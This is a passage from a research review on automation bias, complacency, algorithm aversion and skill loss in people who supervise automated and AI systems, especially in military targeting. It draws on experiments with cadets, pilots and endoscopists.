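Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected much of this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), arguing that complacency and automation bias both come from the way people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs looks where looking seems most useful. Checking a machine that turns out to be working brings no reward, so they check it less often, and nothing corrects the habit until something goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

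The account also covers people who look in the right place and still miss the error. In eye-tracking studies, some people looked directly at information that contradicted a machine without taking it in. Counting a supervisor's glances therefore gives only an upper limit on how much they are checking.

Variable reliability fits this explanation too. When an aid is good for ten minutes and bad for the next ten, people who check it keep finding errors, so they have reason to keep checking. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review, also links consistently accurate aids to more user errors. It adds that people can fail even with a single task if checking the machine is complicated enough, so the reassuring 1993 result from people who had only the gauges to watch may not apply to machines that are harder to check.

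In a newer experiment, *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), Foroughi and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made exactly two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, while 67% noticed the false alarm. The difference makes sense because only the false alarm put something on the screen to disagree with.

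Participants who failed to notice a mistake came to trust the automation more, since as far as they could tell it had made none. This makes trust hard to calibrate, because supervisors learn a machine's error rate only from the errors they catch. A supervisor who catches a third of the errors will tend to believe the machine makes a third as many as it does.

### How far this reaches soldiers

The founding experiments mostly used short sessions, simple displays and people who faced no danger. Mackworth tested military cadets, but their task was to watch a dial. The complacency experiments used a simulated cockpit, and Endsley and Kiris based their task on car journeys.

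In a simulation at the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Barnes had people manage a team of ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated the robots and changed their routes. *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012) reports that a perfectly reliable RoboLeader shortened missions. Chen and Barnes then made it right either 60% or 90% of the time, and prone to either false alarms or misses. The kind of error and the amount of clutter in the scene both affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. People with better spatial ability did better at the tasks that required scanning. A system's reliability rate alone would therefore not predict how well a given soldier will supervise it.

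Driving provides much more evidence from real use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla's then president tried the company's Autopilot, which steers but requires the driver to stay ready to take over, and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver died in the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road safety agency later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

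These drivers had their own lives at stake, which suggests that complacency is not limited to bored volunteers. But unlike soldiers, they had chosen the system, had received little or no training, and had no crew mate beside them. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, still expect armed forces to repeat the pattern unless they train and monitor operators as well as machines. Two of the three were serving officers, but their evidence is mostly about cars and airliners.

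Combat might sharpen operators' attention by giving them a strong reason to look, or weaken it through lack of sleep and too many other tasks. Experiments lasting a few hours in a quiet room cannot show which effect is stronger. Patriot crews and others with operational experience provide cases, but not the controlled comparison that made the 1992 result convincing.

### Whether complacency explains anything

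Critics object that "complacency" is often just a name for the outcome. An investigator concludes that an operator missed a machine's failure because of complacency, then cites the missed failure as the evidence. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that such terms replace one label with another and cannot be proved wrong.

The history of the term "complacency" gives its critics some support. Parasuraman and colleagues report that NASA's database of aviation incidents used it as a coding category and defined it partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator who already knows that the system was broken will judge almost any assumption that it worked to be unjustified. Parasuraman and colleagues also called the term poorly defined. Its boundaries are still unclear, since Kahn and colleagues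 count a drop in vigilance as part of automation bias, where other researchers would call it complacency.

Accident files also leave out trips that ended safely, so they offer no comparison. Christianson and colleagues write that operators failed to monitor effectively in all automated vehicle accidents. Even if that is true, it does not show how many drivers monitored just as little and arrived safely, or how many of the accidents an attentive driver could have prevented.

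Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Attention is limited, so a person who checks a reliable machine less often may be using that attention well. In their view, nobody should call an operator complacent before working out how often the operator should have checked.

The Navy experiment allows a rough estimate of how often someone would have to check the gauges to catch the software's failures. A fault stayed visible for ten seconds if nothing corrected it. Someone who glanced at all four gauges every 30 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would catch a third of the failures, which is about the detection rate usually quoted for automation with constant reliability. Catching 80% would take a glance every 12 or 13 seconds. The participants called complacent therefore seem fairly reasonable, especially since they had been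 told to concentrate on another task.

The people with variable software had the same orders, yet they caught many more failures and did not do measurably worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. Participants therefore seem to have been able to check the software more often with little harm to their other work. An efficient observer should also have watched the software that missed seven faults in 16 much more closely than the software that missed two. Both comparisons count against the idea that participants had found the best use of their attention, although the groups were too small to rule it out. Complacency can explain something when researchers compare how often people look with a standard set beforehand, but it usually explains very little when an accident report gives it as the cause.

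The objection about rational attention also raises a practical question, which is whether a supervisor improves the result at all. Suppose a machine errs at rate q. The supervisor catches a share d of the errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The error rate of the two together is:

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

The first term is the machine's errors that the supervisor doesn't catch, and the second is the errors the supervisor adds. Software that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 labels. A supervisor who catches half of them and never overrides a correct label leaves 50, an error rate of 0.5%. This supervisor has halved the number of errors, even though missing the other half would look very bad in an accident report.

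If the same supervisor also overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct labels, that adds 198 mistakes. The total is then 248, or about 2.5%, which is two and a half times the machine's error rate alone. With the same override rate, even a supervisor who caught all 100 of the machine's mistakes would leave an error rate of about 2%. With d at 50%, supervision reduces errors only if f stays below roughly 0.5%, or one wrong override in 200 correct labels.

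The supervisor cannot simply choose a high d and a low f, because a more suspicious supervisor will usually catch more errors but also reject more correct labels. And d is likely to fall as the machine improves. If old software errs 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 2% of all labels are uncaught errors. If new software errs 1% of the time and the supervisor catches only 34% of the errors, the figure from the Naval Research Laboratory's missed target, that share falls to 0.66%. About a third as many errors get through, even though the supervisor catches a much smaller share of them. The automation conundrum is a reason to expect little from the supervisor of a very good machine, but it does not justify preferring a bad machine.

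All of this assumes that q stays constant. An operator who has learned over six months that a classifier is right 99% of the time may be correct to check it rarely, until the enemy starts covering lorries with netting that was not in its training data. Checking is also how the operator would discover that the error rate had changed, so an operator who has cut back on it will learn of the change late.

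The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example with overrides, supervision prevents 50 of the machine's errors but adds 198 wrong overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a missed machine error is at least about four times as bad as a wrong override. Many commanders would accept that ratio for a proposed strike on a parked vehicle, since a wrong override loses a target that may turn up again, while a wrong strike kills whoever is inside. The ratio is harder to accept for a ship under missile attack, because an operator who overrides a correct "hostile" label may lose the ship.

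## Experiments on following a machine's targeting advice

An officer who receives proposed targets from a machine must accept or reject each one, and either decision can be wrong. This differs from monitoring a machine for rare failures, where the supervisor's usual mistake is checking too seldom.

Missile control was an early military example. In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and they would have only minutes to choose which missile to divert. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot turned engineer, studied software to help them choose. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she warned that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has proposed a solution, especially when time is short. She later suggested that people also have a moral motive for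 deferring to the machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes this "moral buffering" as an often unconscious way to avoid guilt, since a person who defers to a machine can feel that it shares the blame.

Many legal and ethical scholars assume that officers will approve what targeting software proposes without scrutiny. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often make this claim without evidence and overlook the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Several research groups have tested for both tendencies, and their results differ widely.

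### Two errors and how to count them

Researchers need to know what a participant would have answered alone to count errors of commission and cases of algorithm aversion properly. Advice can make the participant's answer worse only if that answer was right to begin with, and better only if it was wrong. When the advice matches the participant's own answer, researchers can't learn anything about deference from the participant keeping it.

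Neither error rate alone shows how well a participant uses the advice, since someone who never changes an answer makes no errors of commission. A good user changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, but needs evidence besides the advice to do so, either on the screen or in memory.

### Civilians

The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely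 hidden.

After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described this source as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still being tested and trained. They randomly chose whether each recommendation was right.

People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little more background, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. However, they did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more AI background may have differed in other ways. Real expertise was very rare in the sample. According to Kahn and colleagues, who reused the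 design in *What is Human in Judgment?*, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the AI knowledge questions correctly.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that made it much harder for participants to check the advice. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, eight greyscale images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory whether it was an enemy or an ally. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children, but never told them whether their answers were right. The robot's opinions were random and agreed with the participant's answer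 half the time.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, 72.1% of initial answers were right. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%, close to chance. They also reversed their decision about firing in 61.9% of disagreements. Whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen made no difference. A second experiment, with 423 people, compared virtual robots that were more or less humanlike. Participants again changed their answers in most disagreements, and the most humanlike robot had modestly more influence than the least humanlike one.

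These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many right and wrong answers participants gave up. In 100 disagreements, about 72 initial answers would be right and 28 wrong. To make 58 changes and end up with 54 right answers, participants must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. That is just over half of their right answers and about 70% of their wrong ones. Their memory gave them some idea of when they were wrong, but not enough to stop the robot's random advice from lowering their accuracy. Across all rounds, accuracy fell less, to about 63%, because it barely dropped when the robot agreed with them.

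Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, but the participants had little reason to trust themselves. Their confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100. It averaged 66 for answers they kept after the robot disagreed and 49 for answers they changed. Someone who thinks their answer is no better than a coin toss can reasonably follow any adviser that seems to have some skill. The robot had admitted that it could be wrong, but it also said it was programmed to process imagery, and participants had no way to discover that it was guessing. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to an untested adviser when they have only a weak memory to rely on, but not whether they would keep deferring after seeing the adviser's mistakes.

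### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, taken from the 2022 data used in Horowitz and Kahn's study.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check all three features. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and AI background, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

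The adjusted rates are higher than the 3.9% figure mainly because they count only rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9% figure apparently also counts rounds with right advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have had about 524 rounds with AI advice. The table behind the 3.9% figure has 516, which is close to that total. Allowing for the different denominators, the two calculations agree fairly well.

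| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Even the adjusted rates understate how often people gave up a right answer, because they include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. Assuming that participants' initial answers were as accurate as in practice and that half of the advice was wrong, the cadets gave up about one in ten right answers when the AI disagreed, and the civilians gave up about one in three. Holbrook's participants gave up more than half of their right answers.

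The figures for algorithm aversion have a much more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, but they had been right 77% of the time in practice. Most of the supposed rejections must therefore be rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

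Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their answer for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in that answer. But the arithmetic suggests that the 44% and 45% figures do not measure aversion at all. They cannot show that cadets and civilians were equally averse or that aversion was more common than bias. Testing either claim would require reanalysing the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong answer.

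The difference in following wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI education, because participants' AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they got 77% of the aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part three years earlier.

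The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The civilians changed about 12% of their answers with either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the researchers had chosen the right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, which in a real army might come from the software's manufacturer.

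Kahn and colleagues also give two sets of overall switching rates. In the text, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and civilians 11.6%, but the summary tables give 14% and 23%. Cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians in both versions, so the discrepancy has little effect on the comparison between the groups. The text may cover only the easier rounds, and the tables all ten. If so, people must have switched much more often in the harder rounds, about 21% of the time for cadets and 34% for civilians.

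### Israeli personnel and Australian trainee officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* used students who had not yet served as officers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so "strong" could describe a large difference or a small one that a sample this size could detect reliably.

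Shereshevsky describes an experiment he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that appears to be the same study. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

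This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence that they check the machine's recommendations. If participants approved 60% of the strikes that officers proposed and 50% of those that software proposed, they would clearly prefer human sources, but they might still have approved that 50% without checking. Automation bias could therefore still be common.

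The same difficulty applies to aversion. Refusing a strike that software recommends is a mistake only if the strike should have gone ahead. Refusal may be the best decision when many civilians are near the target and the officer can see little of the evidence. In the study, personnel were more reluctant to act on a machine's information, but calling this an error would require knowing which recommendations were right.

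Dobos and colleagues used a simpler task with both correct and incorrect machine output. Their 81 participants were cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and almost half had taken a military ethics course. Each played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

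In some clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers gave some clips labels like those of commercial object-recognition software. Some labels were correct and others wrong, and the participants knew that a label could be wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led participants to ignore the labels, or that people prefer to trust their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

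That confidence was often misplaced. If the study used a standard logit model, its published estimates imply that, in the sharper video, participants made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person from the cabin held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have helped a great deal in these clips, but their estimated effect was zero. Participants may have mistaken the camera for a weapon and ignored the label, or they may have recognised the camera and judged the person hostile anyway, which a label could not have prevented.

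In the clips with phones and guns, participants answered correctly about 95% of the time, so correct labels had little room to help. The study was also fairly small, with at most 972 decisions divided among four statistical models. Even in the sharper cabin clips, where the estimated effect was zero, the margin of error was wide enough that correct labels could have raised accuracy with the camera from 29% to about 38%. The results make a large effect unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

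Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) surveyed American military cadets about AI in future wars, and Lushenko (2025) studied trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how forces should use and oversee it. Similarly, the cadets in their own study found AI more exciting than the civilians did, but were much less likely to think it more accurate than humans. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on an index of trust in AI yet followed its wrong advice about half as often, so a survey of trust would have poorly predicted how much they relied on it.

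### Comparing the studies

The experiments measured different things, so their results do not form a simple ranking of groups from most to least deferential.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the evidence? | Did they hear that the advice might be wrong? | Length of use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes in easier rounds, partly in harder ones | Some advisers were "still undergoing testing" | Ten decisions | Most automation bias among people with a little AI background |
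| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 people | Only from memory | Yes | 12 decisions | People changed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed (first experiment) |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Some advisers were "still undergoing testing" | Ten decisions, about 12 minutes for cadets | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, civilians about 18% |
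| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | More fully when they received explanations | The abstract does not mention a warning | Two experiments | Personnel were averse to the algorithm, less so with explanations |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, on video | Yes | 12 clips, about four minutes in total | Labels had no significant effect |

Warnings cannot explain why Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot while the Australian trainees ignored labels, because the robot had told participants it could be wrong and the trainees had received a similar warning.

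None of these studies measured errors of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not. To test for omission in the Australian task, researchers could have the software label every rifle in the first 50 clips and leave one unlabelled in the next. Someone who had come to rely on the labels might then miss that rifle, even if they had never followed a wrong label.

The experiments also lacked the pressures of combat. The participants were students who had to consider simulated deaths, but they were not under fire, had no commander waiting for more targets, and had slept as usual. Fatigue may make an officer accept recommendations more easily, though having seen a bad strike may lead an officer to reject them.

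The experiments were too short for participants to form habits. They made only 10 or 12 decisions in the studies that report the number, and in the aircraft and robot experiments they did not learn after each decision whether the machine had been right. An officer who has used a good system for six months has seen it succeed many times, and research on complacency suggests that people would check such a system least. An experiment in which advice is right half the time may therefore underestimate how much people defer to a system that is right 95% of the time. It could also underestimate how averse a unit is to using a system when it remembers one terrible error.

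### Whether people defer when the evidence is gone

The results may differ because people rely on advice more when they cannot check it. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check it against and gave up more than half of their right answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had the image and a guide, and gave up far fewer. The Australian trainees could watch the person themselves, and the labels had no measurable effect.

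Some evidence within the studies supports the same conclusion, and it is more useful because it compares people doing the same task. Holbrook's participants were much less confident in the answers they changed than in those they kept. If the two sets of switching rates from the cadet study reflect easier and harder rounds, hiding part of the aircraft roughly tripled switching, from 6.5% to about 21% among cadets and from 11.6% to about 34% among civilians. That interpretation relies on a guess about how the researchers calculated the rates, which anyone with the data could check quickly.

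Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable because the studies differed in so many other ways. Holbrook's adviser was a talking robot with facial expressions, and it gave its opinion after participants had answered. The Australian software only put labels on the screen, which participants could see while they were deciding. The Australian participants also had military training. Any of these differences could have affected how much people deferred.

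The Israeli experiments are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that missing evidence always makes people defer to machines. Personnel with little information were less willing to act on the software's recommendations than on recommendations from human officers, and the gap closed when they received more detail.

This may be because people without evidence look for the safest available answer, which is not always the machine's. Someone asked to approve a strike can refuse, and refusing may seem especially safe when civilians are nearby. Holbrook's participants had to label every image as enemy or ally, so they could not express doubt by refusing to answer. Even so, they were less likely to change their answer when they had first identified an ally than when they had first identified an enemy, which suggests that they too leaned towards not killing.

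More evidence can also give people good reasons to accept advice. An officer who sees why the software has identified a building as a weapons store may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused. If the software is wrong, the same details may reveal the mistake. Useful evidence should therefore make people accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice. A study that measures only the overall approval rate cannot show whether explanations have this effect or make every recommendation more persuasive.

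A direct test would give soldiers the same images and recommendations, but remove the images for half the soldiers before the advice arrived. The researchers would record each soldier's initial answer and include both right and wrong advice. They would also vary whether the soldier could safely decline to act, because an air-defence operator facing a possible missile may have no safe way to refuse.

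## Skill loss, attachment and moral distance over time

Participants in the targeting experiments used a machine for only minutes, too briefly to become dependent on it. Almost nobody has tested soldiers' unaided performance before and after long use of a system. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness' *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a rapid review for a US Army group, found little research on the psychological effects of working with military machines. It identifies skill loss as a risk but cites no measurement of it.

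Most of the evidence therefore comes from airline pilots and doctors, or from interviews and philosophical argument. It covers four ways reliance could turn into dependence.

| Route | What would change | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it makes soldiers dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | People practise less and do worse unaided | Moderate for some skills, mixed for others | Almost none |
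| Attachment | People come to care about a machine | Good for feelings, anecdotal for decisions | None |
| Moral | People feel less responsible, or lose practice in moral judgment | Indirect for responsibility, none for lost judgment | None |
| Organisational | The unit cuts staff, training and fallback procedures | Follows directly once the cuts are made | Plausible, but with few measurements |

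### Airline pilots without their automation

The argument about skill loss is that someone who hands a task to a machine practises it less, gets worse at it, and so has more reason to hand it over next time. Airline pilots are a good group to study because autopilots took over much of their work decades ago, and researchers can safely switch the automation off in a simulator.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. Even so, the group's hand-flying was mostly sound.

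The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with it. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer, only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one still knew how to tune the beacon, but they had lost track of where they were and what came next.

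The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When every airspeed reading went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 15 still triggered the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

The pattern matches the results of an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their skill at the controls, but their memory for procedures faded. However, that experiment tested the effect of a break from flying. The 747 study had no earlier scores and no comparison group, so it cannot show that its pilots had once done better. The copilot in the 747 study carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a copilot on a real flight, did not give advice or point out problems.

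Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. They suggest that following along while the computer navigates preserves pilots' navigation skills. But inattentive pilots may simply make more errors, whatever they did in previous years.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

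The results conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* compared average deviations. A pilot who is out of practice can deviate more on average and still stay within 300 feet. Automation may not be the only cause of skill loss, because long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month.

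Supervising a machine is a skill that can fade. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work and interact seemed to fade more than other kinds of knowledge. The groups were too small to confirm this, but if it holds, reservists might return after a year less able to do a task by hand and to supervise the software that does it.

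### Doctors before and after AI

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, do work somewhat like that of an analyst watching drone footage. They move a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 very experienced doctors performed without the software, in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

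The drop is large, but the study was observational and the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

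Three months is also a very short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the software. If so, the problem was closer to complacency than forgetting, and it might disappear once the software was permanently removed.

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose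 from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was no better than their rate before AI.

The trial found no skill loss, but it could have missed some. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the software, so if they lost no skill, it may be because they never relied on it.

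Other studies of the same task tend to support Norway's result. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that a reassuring signal. However, doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but they studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

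### What carries over to soldiers

Doctors who use detection software still search the whole bowel themselves, but an analyst who opens only the clips that software has flagged no longer searches at all, and so loses far more practice. The medical results may therefore understate the loss of skill in a unit that has stopped looking at unflagged footage. They apply better to operators who watch the full video while the software draws boxes on it.

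The doctors also worked without AI on some days throughout the Polish study, whereas a crew might go a whole tour without sorting tracks by hand. Members who joined after the software arrived may never have learned how, and a study of veterans would not detect this.

No study has followed the whole loop, in which less practice leads to poorer skill, poorer skill to greater reliance, and greater reliance to even less practice. The pilot studies support the first step, since people who practise less seem to perform worse at some tasks. The step from poorer skill to greater reliance has only indirect support, such as Holbrook's finding that people gave up their answers more readily when they had less confidence in them. That step also requires people to notice that their skill has declined. A crew that has not noticed may rely on the system no more than before, then switch it off with too much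 confidence in their own skill.

### Attachment to machines

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel about their robots for her doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional* (2013). Some had named their robots, and some felt angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions. The interviews are good evidence of the feelings but less reliable on the decisions, because few professionals would admit to an interviewer that they had risked a colleague to protect a robot.

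In one anecdote, sympathy for a robot did change a decision. The Washington Post's *Bots on the Ground* (2007) describes a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it inhumane. However, this was only an exercise, and no human life depended on the robot.

In *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, James Johnson (2023) uses a psychological theory by Epley and colleagues to explain why soldiers might treat machines as people. According to this theory, people explain a machine in human terms because they know far more about humans, because they strongly want to understand or predict what it will do, or because they are lonely. All three could apply to a soldier at an isolated post whose life depends on a machine that nobody can fully explain. Designers also encourage this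 tendency because human-like features can make people more willing to accept a machine and cooperate with it.

In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) went further than in his 2023 article, suggesting that soldiers might come to see AI "teammates" as more deserving of protection than human enemies. They might also make less effort when they think a machine is capable. He compares this to drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. The comparison is evidence that people adjust to safety equipment, but not that they become attached to it, since drivers don't see brakes as colleagues. Johnson acknowledges that much of the discussion in his 2023 article is speculative and relies mainly on civilian studies.

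The closest experimental evidence is that Holbrook's most humanlike robot influenced participants modestly more than the others did. But this was an effect of appearance on people who met the robot for a single session. Attachment grows out of shared history, which the experiment did not include.

Strong attachment to a robot might not make a unit dependent on it. A bomb-disposal technician who hates to lose a robot may leave it in the truck and walk up to the device, which is dangerous but means using the machine less. Attachment would cause dependence only if people refused to work without a particular machine, or kept trusting it after it had started to fail. Researchers could test for this misplaced trust by giving some teams the same robot for six months and others a different one each week, then introducing identical faults and recording how long each team took to report them.

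### Moral buffering

Cummings argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between a person and a killing. Her argument holds only if the interface makes the killing feel more distant, people who feel distant feel less responsible, and people who feel less responsible take less care.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s support a link between distance and harm. About 65% of participants gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock to a person in another room, compared with 40% when the person was in the same room. An experimenter gave the participants orders and no computer advised them, so the result concerns distance and authority more than automation.

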